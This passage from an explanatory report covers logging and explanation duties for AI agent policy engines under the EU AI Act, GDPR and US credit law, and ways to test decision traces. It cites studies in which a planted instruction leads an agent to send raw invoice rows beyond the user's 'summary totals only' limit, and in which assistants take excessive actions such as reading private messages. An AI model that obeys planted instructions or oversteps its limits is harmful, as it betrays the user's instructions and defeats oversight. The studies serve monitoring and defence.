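| Keep the logs for at least six months (AI Act, Articles 19 and 26) | provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | whoever monitors the system | high-risk AI systems |
| Explain a decision (AI Act, Article 86) | deployer | the person affected | decisions based on most kinds of high-risk system in Annex III |
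| Explain the logic of an automated decision (GDPR, Article 15) | whoever controls the data | the person whose data it is | fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects |

A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. A shop that builds its own agent can be both.

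Article 86 gives the affected person a right to an explanation but not to the logs. Article 12 does not require the logs to contain enough information to write that explanation, so a deployer could keep every log the Act requires and still be unable to explain a decision.

### What Article 12 asks a log to contain

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to spotting risks and substantial changes to the system, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use.

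The article lists minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The article doesn't mention rules, conditions or policy versions.

Read literally, Article 12 may therefore allow a log that contains only "denied", but such a log would serve the three purposes badly. For example, a log of outcomes wouldn't show someone monitoring the system that the 450-euro refund went through without a sanctions check. Recording the result of each rule is a good way to comply with Article 12, though the text doesn't require it.

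Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail, but they are late. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC started a separate project on AI system logging, numbered 24970. An operator who adopts a logging standard should check whether it requires recording the result of each rule or only events such as inputs, outputs and errors.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of such events are not enough when people and AI systems work together on high-risk tasks. It attributes many serious failures to confusion over who was responsible for what, or to human oversight that nobody exercised. This is one interpretation of Article 12, which is loosely worded, and it concerns the people around the system more than the rules inside it. It supports having a policy engine record who approved an action and what they were shown, as well as the fact that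 it was approved.

### How long to keep the logs

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so six months may be too short. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change the period. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law requires.

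Microsoft's toolkit deletes records after 90 days by default, about half the six-month minimum. If the shop's agent were high-risk, keeping the basic fields and snapshots for six months would take about 175 GB instead of 86 GB.

The words "under their control" matter when a cloud company runs the policy engine. A deployer who receives only an "allow" or "deny" may have no log to keep, because the supplier holds the rule results. The deployer will still need those results to explain a decision, so the contract should give it access to them.

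### Dates after the 2026 amendment

These logging duties don't apply yet. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did so six days before they were due to begin. Articles 12, 19 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The legislators gave late technical standards as one reason for the postponement.

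The date from which Article 86 applies is less clear. The amendment postpones three sections of Chapter III, but the right to an explanation is in Chapter IX. Going by the wording, that right has applied since 2 August 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the same date.

Two other provisions make it doubtful that anyone can currently exercise the Article 86 right to an explanation. Article 86 covers decisions based on high-risk systems, but the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. The amended Article 111 also exempts systems already on the market when Chapter III begins to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, the exemption is from the whole Act, including Article 86. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

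A deployer is safer treating the right to an explanation as already in force, even though it could argue from these provisions that it does not have to give one before December 2027. It needs the same records to meet the GDPR, which applies now, and an agent may soon lose its exemption if its developers keep redesigning it.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The European Commission's *Article 86* entitles an affected person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of two things: the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure, and the main elements of the decision. Several conditions apply:

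- The deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them similarly significantly.
- The person considers that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- No other EU law already gives them the right to an explanation.

AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, concludes from the last condition that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR's right doesn't apply. The clearest example is a decision a person makes with an AI system's help. Suppose a bank's agent assesses a loan application, the policy engine escalates it, and a loan officer refuses it because of the agent's assessment. The GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions may not apply, since a person decided. Article 86 could still require the bank to explain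 the agent's role in the decision.

The trace described in earlier sections contains much of what the bank would need. The deciding rules supply the main elements of the engine's part of the decision, and the source of each value helps show the AI system's role. The trace doesn't include the loan officer's own reasons, so the bank has to record them separately.

### Dun & Bradstreet and the ten-euro phone contract

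Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make them if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

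The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled what that phrase requires. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and said it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. According to the Austrian court, that information suggested very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month.

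An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK should receive the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the value she was given for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list scores produced by the same method over a year, so that CK could check the answer.

The Court of Justice instead held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. A company must still explain its calculation, however complex it is.

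For a policy engine, this means that sending the person the trace is not enough, because a complete trace is a description of every step. An explanation that departs from the trace also fails, because it doesn't describe what the engine applied. CK's case shows the danger of an answer that is short and readable but doesn't match the decision. Under the judgment, the explanation Dun & Bradstreet owed her included an account of that mismatch.

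The explanation must also let the person understand which of their personal data the system used. The refund trace contains only the classifier's score, so the shop would also need a list of the classifier's inputs.

The Court suggested that, for profiling like CK's, the national court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A trace can support this kind of explanation well, and the smallest sets of changes worked out earlier for the refund are examples of it. The Court did not make this form of explanation compulsory or hold that it would be enough in every case.

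### Trade secrets and other people's data

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy allowed it to tell CK nothing more. Austrian law supported such refusals as a general rule, but the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that EU law doesn't permit a general exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or personal data about others, must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court. That body then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may learn.

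If the customer has a right to an explanation, the shop doesn't make the final decision on whether its fraud threshold or other people's claims stay secret. It can withhold the disputed details from the customer at first, but it must be able to show them to the authority, which it can't do if its software discarded the threshold or the inputs after making the decision.

*EXTree* drops every suggestion that involves a hidden condition. This remains a sensible default for routine messages, but an empty result is not a lawful answer to someone who has this right. Under the GDPR, concern for trade secrets should not lead to a refusal to provide any information at all.

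### Specific reasons in United States credit law

American credit law has a narrower requirement. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The lender can't satisfy Regulation B by saying only that the applicant didn't meet its internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score.

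Suppose a lender's policy engine denies a loan because a model's score is too low. The trace correctly identifies the deciding rule, but Regulation B does not accept "your score was below our limit" as a reason. The lender has to find out which factors lowered the score, such as missed payments or a short credit history. According to the regulation's official commentary, these must be factors the lender actually considered, and giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

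An American lender can comply by giving accurate reasons for its decision, without explaining its procedure. In the EU, the person affected must be able to understand how the organisation used their data. A list of the rules that decided the outcome is closer to the American requirement, as long as it includes the reasons behind any model score.

In 2022 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a circular applying the duty to complex algorithms. Circulars are only guidance, and the Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025. The duty to give specific reasons doesn't depend on this guidance, because it is in Regulation B. The regulation also requires lenders to keep records of consumer applications for 25 months, more than four times the AI Act's minimum for logs.

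None of this applies to the 640-euro refund, which isn't an application for credit.

### Does the customer have a right to an explanation?

The AI Act's logging and explanation duties almost certainly don't cover the refund agent. *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026) lists the areas in Annex III, which include biometrics, education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. Handling refunds for a shop isn't among them. The fraud classifier doesn't change this, since Annex III's entry on creditworthiness excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

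Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as Kowalski summarises them, a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk. A high-risk system remains so even if a person must approve its decisions. A system in a listed area can still be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk and does only limited work, such as a narrow procedural task.

Companies that sell agent platforms have less certainty than the shop does. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the draft guidelines would bring a multi-purpose platform into scope unless its documentation, marketing and contracts consistently exclude high-risk uses. A supplier whose customers might use the same agent for both refunds and recruitment should plan for logging now.

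The GDPR is harder to apply to the refund. If a member of staff really reviews the denied request and can pay it, the engine's denial is a step towards a human decision, and Article 22 probably doesn't apply. If nobody reviews it, the decision is fully automated, and whether Article 22 applies depends on whether losing 640 euros affects the customer significantly. It may, particularly if the customer has a legal right to the money. The sum in CK's case was small, and the Court still answered on the basis that Article 22 applied, although it wasn't asked to rule on that point.

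An outside supplier of the fraud score could also have duties. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on that score. Rule 3 relies on the score very heavily, because it denies every refund with a score of 0.8 or more.

If the customer does have the right, the message about "automatic checks" doesn't satisfy it. Suppose that the classifier uses the customer's order history and previous claims. The shop could write:

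> Our system refused your refund of 640 euros automatically. A refund of this size needs approval from our staff, and yours had none. A fraud check based on your orders and previous claims also blocked it. We would have paid the refund if our staff had approved it and your fraud score had been lower. You can ask a member of staff to look at your case, and you can send us anything you would like them to consider.

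This version identifies the data and shows the customer what would have changed the result, but omits the fraud threshold. If the customer challenged that omission, an authority or court would decide whether the shop had to disclose more.

Even without a right to an explanation, the customer can ask for a copy of the personal data the shop holds about them, which may include entries in the trace. Data that a company generates about a person can also be personal data, so this right may cover a fraud score that a classifier produced. The GDPR limits the right where a copy would harm the rights of others.

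The table applies the EU rules to several agent actions:

| Decision | AI Act logs | Explanation to a person |
|---|---|---|
| The engine blocks an agent from pushing code to a shared server | not required | not required |
| The engine denies a refund, and staff then decide | not required | probably not required |
| The engine denies a refund, and nobody reviews it | not required | possibly required by the GDPR |
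| An agent rejects a job applicant, and no person is involved | required from 2 December 2027 | required by the GDPR |
| A manager rejects a job applicant on an agent's advice | required from 2 December 2027 | required by Article 86, subject to the doubts about its date |

(The last two rows assume a high-risk recruitment system that is not exempt as an older system.)

Most actions that agents propose, such as searching files, running tests or drafting a message, are more like the first row, because refusing them has no significant effect on anyone's rights. For these actions, neither the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems nor the GDPR's right to an explanation requires the operator to record which rules matched. The operator may still need that record to find faults, satisfy a contract or investigate an attack. If the record contains personal data, the GDPR limits how long the operator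 may keep it, though no minimum period applies.

The GDPR itself may change. According to Kowalski, the European Parliament was still considering a second set of amendments on data protection and privacy in mid-August 2026, and further negotiations were likely before any final text.

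## Testing the trace and the explanation

An operator who owes someone an explanation needs to know that the explanation is right. Five tests can establish this. They start with the trace, because a faithful explanation of a wrong trace is also wrong.

| Test | Pass condition | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The stored request and policy version give the same decision and the same result for every rule. | The record lacks something the engine used, or names the wrong version. |
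| Deletion | Removing rules changes the decision exactly when the trace predicts it. | The trace names the wrong deciding rules or omits one. |
| Seeded faults | When a tester breaks something on purpose, the trace shows the fault at the rule it affects. | A real fault of that kind would go unnoticed. |
| Claim check | A stored record supports every claim in the explanation. | The explanation contains an invention or a bad inference. |
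| Reader test | Readers predict decisions or correct requests better than people who learned only "denied". | The explanation may be true, but it doesn't help. |

Replay, deletion and seeded-fault tests don't need human readers, so software can run them whenever someone changes the policy, the engine or the log format. The shop should run them on a copy of the engine that isn't connected to the real refund tool, because otherwise a test might send money to a customer.

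### Replaying a sample of records

A replay can return the right decision for the wrong reasons. For example, if it reruns the fraud classifier and gets a score below 0.8, rule 2 still denies the 640-euro refund, so a tester who compares only the decisions will miss the changed score. The tester has to compare every rule's result and the values behind it.

The tester should also cut the replay off from the network to check that the record contains every fact the engine needs. If the replay stops, the engine had to look up something that the record lacks.

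When a replay does not match its record, a second replay helps to find the cause. If the two replays differ, something changes between runs, such as a model's output or the clock. If they match each other but not the record, the likely cause is a missing input, a wrong policy version or a newer engine.

Two replays may not be enough when a model judges a condition. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, used a language model to label agents' tools by what they can do, such as spend money or delete something, so that users could write rules about the labels. Yan had the model label ten ambiguous tools and ten clear ones ten times each. The clear tools got the same labels every time, but the action labels for five of the ambiguous ones varied between runs. A rule that depends on such a label could match in one replay and not in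 the next.

If 300 randomly chosen records all replay correctly, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than one record in 100 would fail. At 200,000 decisions a day, the log could still include nearly 2,000 bad records daily. A random sample may also miss rare cases, so the tester should add at least one record for each deciding rule, one default denial and one decision in which a rule failed.

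### Deleting the cited rules

Replay is a poor check on the list of deciding rules, because an engine that compiles the list wrongly will make the same mistake again. To test the list, the tester removes the cited rules from a copy of the policy and evaluates the request again. For the 640-euro refund, a correct engine gives these results when any deny wins:

| Rules removed | Decision | Why |
|---|---|---|
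| 2 | deny | rule 3 still matches |
| 3 | deny | rule 2 still matches |
| 2 and 3, if a missing region counts as false | allow | only rule 5 matches |
| 2 and 3, if an error leads to a denial | deny | the engine cannot evaluate rule 4 |
| 1 | deny | rule 1 had not matched, so nothing changes |

The first two rows don't show that the trace was wrong to cite rules 2 and 3, because a rule can decide the outcome without being necessary for it. The decisive check is to remove both rules together. If the engine still denies the refund, either the missing region caused the denial or the trace left out a deny rule, and the new trace should show which.

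The same check on the unapproved refund of 1,200 euros ends in a default denial. This counts as a pass because the original trace showed that rule 5 had not matched.

Rule 1 is a control. The trace marks it as not matched, so if removing it changed the decision, the trace would be wrong. For a policy with hundreds of rules, the tester only needs to remove each deciding rule by itself, then all of them together, then a few rules that the trace marks as irrelevant.

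### Seeding faults

A trace can pass both of these tests on ordinary requests and still not show that a rule is broken. To check for this, the tester breaks something on purpose and gives the resulting trace to a colleague who doesn't know what is wrong. The trace passes if the colleague can find the fault from the trace alone.

To test a misspelt field in rule 4, a 450-euro refund for a customer with a known, permitted region and a fraud score of 0.40 is a better choice than the 640-euro refund. The 640-euro request has no region, so rule 4 fails even if the field is spelt correctly.

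| Fault | A trace that passes | A trace that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Misspell `region` as `regoin` in rule 4 | rule 4: error; no field named `regoin` | rule 4: false |
| Disconnect the fraud classifier | rule 3: error; classifier did not respond | rule 3: false |
| Send the amount as text | rules 2 and 5: value "450", type text | rules 2 and 5: value 450 |
| Load an empty sanctions list | rule 4: false; list version, 0 entries | rule 4: false |

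The engine could allow the refund in all four cases, as it would without the fault, so a test that checked only the decision might miss the fault. Cedar would pass the misspelt field case, but an engine that follows the Agent OS draft would fail it.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable test of a monitor that tracks which data went into each file an agent creates. In the paper's example, a user lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only". A planted instruction makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so only the file's history shows the violation. If that history is incomplete, the monitor returns "unknown" instead of "allowed".

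The monitor flagged 107 of 120 prepared violations, returned "unknown" for six and missed seven. When Hossain and colleagues then withheld part of the event data, detection fell from 69 to 51 among the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. The system blocked unknown cases as well as violations, so forbidden actions that went through rose only from six to eight in 120 runs, but the agent completed 76.7% of its legitimate tasks.

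A tester should count faults that appear as "unknown" separately from those that look like a normal result, such as a rule marked `false`. An unknown may prompt someone to investigate, while a normal-looking result gives them no reason to.

### What the completeness score measures

The completeness score in Microsoft's toolkit may look like a substitute for these tests. It counts five fields, including the agent's trust score and the list of policy rules evaluated, according to Microsoft's *Decision Bill of Materials (Decision BOM)*.

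A full score doesn't show whether any rules were skipped. In Microsoft's example, the record that scores 100% lists two rules, `max-transfer` and `rate-limit`, which both allowed the transfer. Suppose the policy had a third rule, which failed with an error and was never logged. The score would still be 100%, because the list of evaluated rules would not be empty. The record also has an optional field for the policies in force, which an auditor could compare with the list of evaluated rules, but the example scores 100% with that field empty.

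The score can even favour the worse of two records. The shop doesn't give its agent a trust score, so its full trace of the refund would lose a fifth of the marks:

| Record of the 640-euro refund | Microsoft's score | Rules accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| names only rule 2, but includes a trust score | 100% | 1 of 5 |
| has a result or reason code for every rule, but no trust score | 80% | 5 of 5 |

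The right-hand column gives the share of rules in the stored policy version that have a result or a reason code in the record. This is a better measure for anyone checking a decision, but it shows only that the entries exist. Replay, deletion and seeded faults test whether the entries are correct.

Actions that never reach the enforcement point leave no trace to score, so an operator has to measure coverage separately, as Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026) argue in *guardscope*.

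### Checking each claim

Once the trace has passed, the tester can compare the explanation with it. Suppose a language model writes this for the support desk:

> The refund was denied because it is over 500 euros and has no approval. The customer passed the sanctions check. The fraud score was also too high because of the customer's recent claims.

| Claim | Trace entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The refund is over 500 euros and has no approval. | rule 2: 640 > 500; approval = none | supported |
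| The customer passed the sanctions check. | rule 4: region missing; result unknown | contradicted |
| The fraud score was too high. | rule 3: 0.83 ≥ 0.8 | supported |
| Recent claims raised the score. | none | unsupported |

The last sentence of the explanation makes two claims, and only one has support. A checker that looked for one matching entry per sentence would pass it, so the tester should split sentences into claims first. A contradicted claim points to a fault in whatever wrote the explanation. An unsupported claim may still be true, but the shop should delete it unless someone can find a record that supports it.

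Checking each claim in an explanation against the trace doesn't reveal omissions, such as the fraud score missing from "This refund needs approval". The tester should also go through each deciding rule and error in the trace and ask whether the explanation's intended reader needs to know about it.

A person or another language model has to judge whether an entry supports a claim, and that checker needs testing too. The shop could plant 20 false claims among real explanations. If the checker finds only 14, it misses three in ten, so a clean result from it is weak evidence that the explanations are accurate. A model used as a checker should be given the trace, since Vineis and colleagues found that a model without the structured report rated far more explanations good than people did.

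### Testing the explanation on readers

An explanation can pass the claim check and still be useless to the person who asked. To test the manager's explanation from earlier, the shop could show it to staff, take it away, and ask what the engine would do with three other refunds. All three are for delivered orders from customers in permitted regions:

| Refund | Correct prediction |
|---|---|
| 640 euros, approved, fraud score 0.83 | deny |
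| 640 euros, approved, fraud score 0.40 | allow |
| 450 euros, no approval, fraud score 0.85 | deny |

A second group should answer the same questions after reading only "denied", because some people will guess correctly without the explanation. Alternatively, the shop could ask both groups what they would do to get the original refund paid. A good answer mentions both approval and the fraud score.

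Predicting a system's advice is harder than it looks. In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) asked 45 people without diabetes to imagine they were patients receiving computer advice on insulin doses. One group got a rule with each piece of advice, for example that the system had advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose above 30. Another group got examples of similar past situations, and a third got no explanation. After 18 practice cases, everyone predicted the system's advice in 30 new cases and named the factor that would decide it.

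The rules helped people name the deciding factor, but neither rules nor examples reliably improved their predictions. People who had read the rules also believed they understood the system better, but across all participants, perceived understanding had almost no correlation with prediction accuracy (r = −0.007). Evaluators therefore need to test whether people can predict what the system will do, not just ask them whether the explanation was clear.

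Several participants told the researchers that they wanted to know the reason behind a rule, much as MYCIN's students had. *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) reports an experiment in which twenty practising auditors judged the conclusions of a simulated expert system. The system gave three kinds of explanation: a trace of its reasoning, a justification, and an account of its overall strategy. Justifications, which give such reasons, changed the auditors' attitudes towards the system the most. But the experiment measured how acceptable the advice became, in a field where nobody can readily verify whether a conclusion is correct. The result is a good reason to store the insurance limit beside rule 2, but it isn't evidence that justifications help people catch mistakes.

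The type of question also matters. In a 2009 study by Lim, Dey and Avrahami, as van der Waa and colleagues summarise it, rules helped people understand a system's behaviour, especially when the rules explained why the system did something rather than why it didn't do something else. But Miller found that people usually have an alternative in mind when they ask why. Someone who asks "Why didn't the engine pay?" may be satisfied with a direct answer and still learn less about how the engine works than they would from an explanation of what it did. The shop should test the wording on the task it is meant to support, whether that is fixing one refund or learning the policy.

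### People approving agents' actions

The study by Hossain and colleagues comes closest to testing a trace against an explanation. One group of reviewers got a full log in time order, and another got the same facts with a short statement of the action's consequence, linked to the log entries behind it. Two other groups got less information. Each group had 20 volunteers, and each volunteer approved or denied 12 actions, half of which broke the user's instructions.

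| What reviewers saw | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| the exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| the user's instructions and the full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| the same facts, with a linked summary | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

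Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts at all. After adjustment, the rate of forbidden approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the linked summary than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the summary may have had no advantage over the log. When violations passed through several intermediate files, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with either display. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may be too compressed for such cases and that reviewers may need to see the derivation step by step.

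Reliably detecting a drop from 32.5% to 24.2% would take about 460 decisions on forbidden actions for each display, even if every decision were independent, and this study had 120. A shop with ten support staff can't measure a difference that small. But if it finds that eight of the ten wrongly think a manager's approval will release the refund, that is reason enough to rewrite the message.

Also, far fewer than half of the requests that real reviewers see are forbidden, so reviewers may stop reading the prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference. A high approval rate is therefore not evidence that an explanation works.

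Yan found that people can approve too much even when the prompts are plain. In the main part of the study, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond the task. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these. Those who first wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence blocked only 39.6%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked them about an excessive action, they approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on every action.

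The prompts described each action in the same words for both groups, so the wording can't explain the difference. Yan assigned some of the rule-writers to their group after random assignment ended, which weakens the comparison. But both groups reported a high sense of control, so feeling in control is also a poor criterion for passing the test.

### Trust without better judgement

Explanations can also make people trust a system more without making them better at judging it. In a second experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, 45 new participants received insulin advice that was wrong a third of the time. Those who got explanations followed the advice more often than those who got none, but they didn't make the correct decision more often.

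This can happen even when people know what the system has missed. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants knew that an AI system lacked a crucial fact. They agreed with it 77.3% of the time when they saw only its answer, and 81.3% when they also saw brief reasoning. A tidy explanation of why an order counts as delivered could likewise sway a manager who knows that the parcel went to the wrong address.

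People can become more confident after reading an AI system's explanation without becoming more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly by themselves, 49.8% after seeing the system's answer and 48.8% after reading its explanation, even though their confidence had risen.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 12 employees of a large technology company judged whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. They had the agent's ordinary log for every question. For half of the questions, they also had a checklist of the task's requirements, with a green tick for each one met and links to the evidence. Accuracy was 72.9% with the log alone and 77.1% with the checklist, too small a difference to mean much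 with 12 people. Worryingly, when reviewers accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the checklist (4.82 out of 7) than with the log alone (3.64).

The researchers had made the ticks match the agent's log, even where the log was wrong. An explanation of a policy decision can be wrong in the same way. If the context snapshot contains a forged approval, the explanation "A manager approved this refund" is faithful to the trace and passes the claim check, even though it is false.

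Reviewers who seem diligent can miss such errors too. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected their agents' output, but did not generate the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found the defects far more often on some tasks than on others.

Explanations usually seem to add little to accuracy, but these results do not show that they generally do harm. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined experiments from 27 articles, with 7,706 participants. Adding explanations to an AI system's advice improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias the gain was 0.05, which chance could explain, and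 in those with the highest it was 0.28.

However, explanations may work when they make checking easier. Hossain and colleagues cite 2023 research by Vasconcelos and others in support of this. Much of a policy trace is easy to check. Anyone can confirm that 640 is more than 500, and a link to the approval queue shows whether a manager signed. Readers can't check a fraud score of 0.83 this way, so they are most likely to misplace their trust in such scores and in facts that the engine received from elsewhere.

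Hossain and colleagues call for a study that gives reviewers deliberately wrong summaries and measures how many they catch. The shop could run a small version by giving staff 50 practice refunds, ten of them with a planted error, such as an order marked "delivered" that the courier's record shows in transit. Half the staff would work from the trace and half from the explanation, with links to the same records. The explanation passes if its readers catch at least as many errors as the trace's readers and reject no more of the 40 sound refunds.
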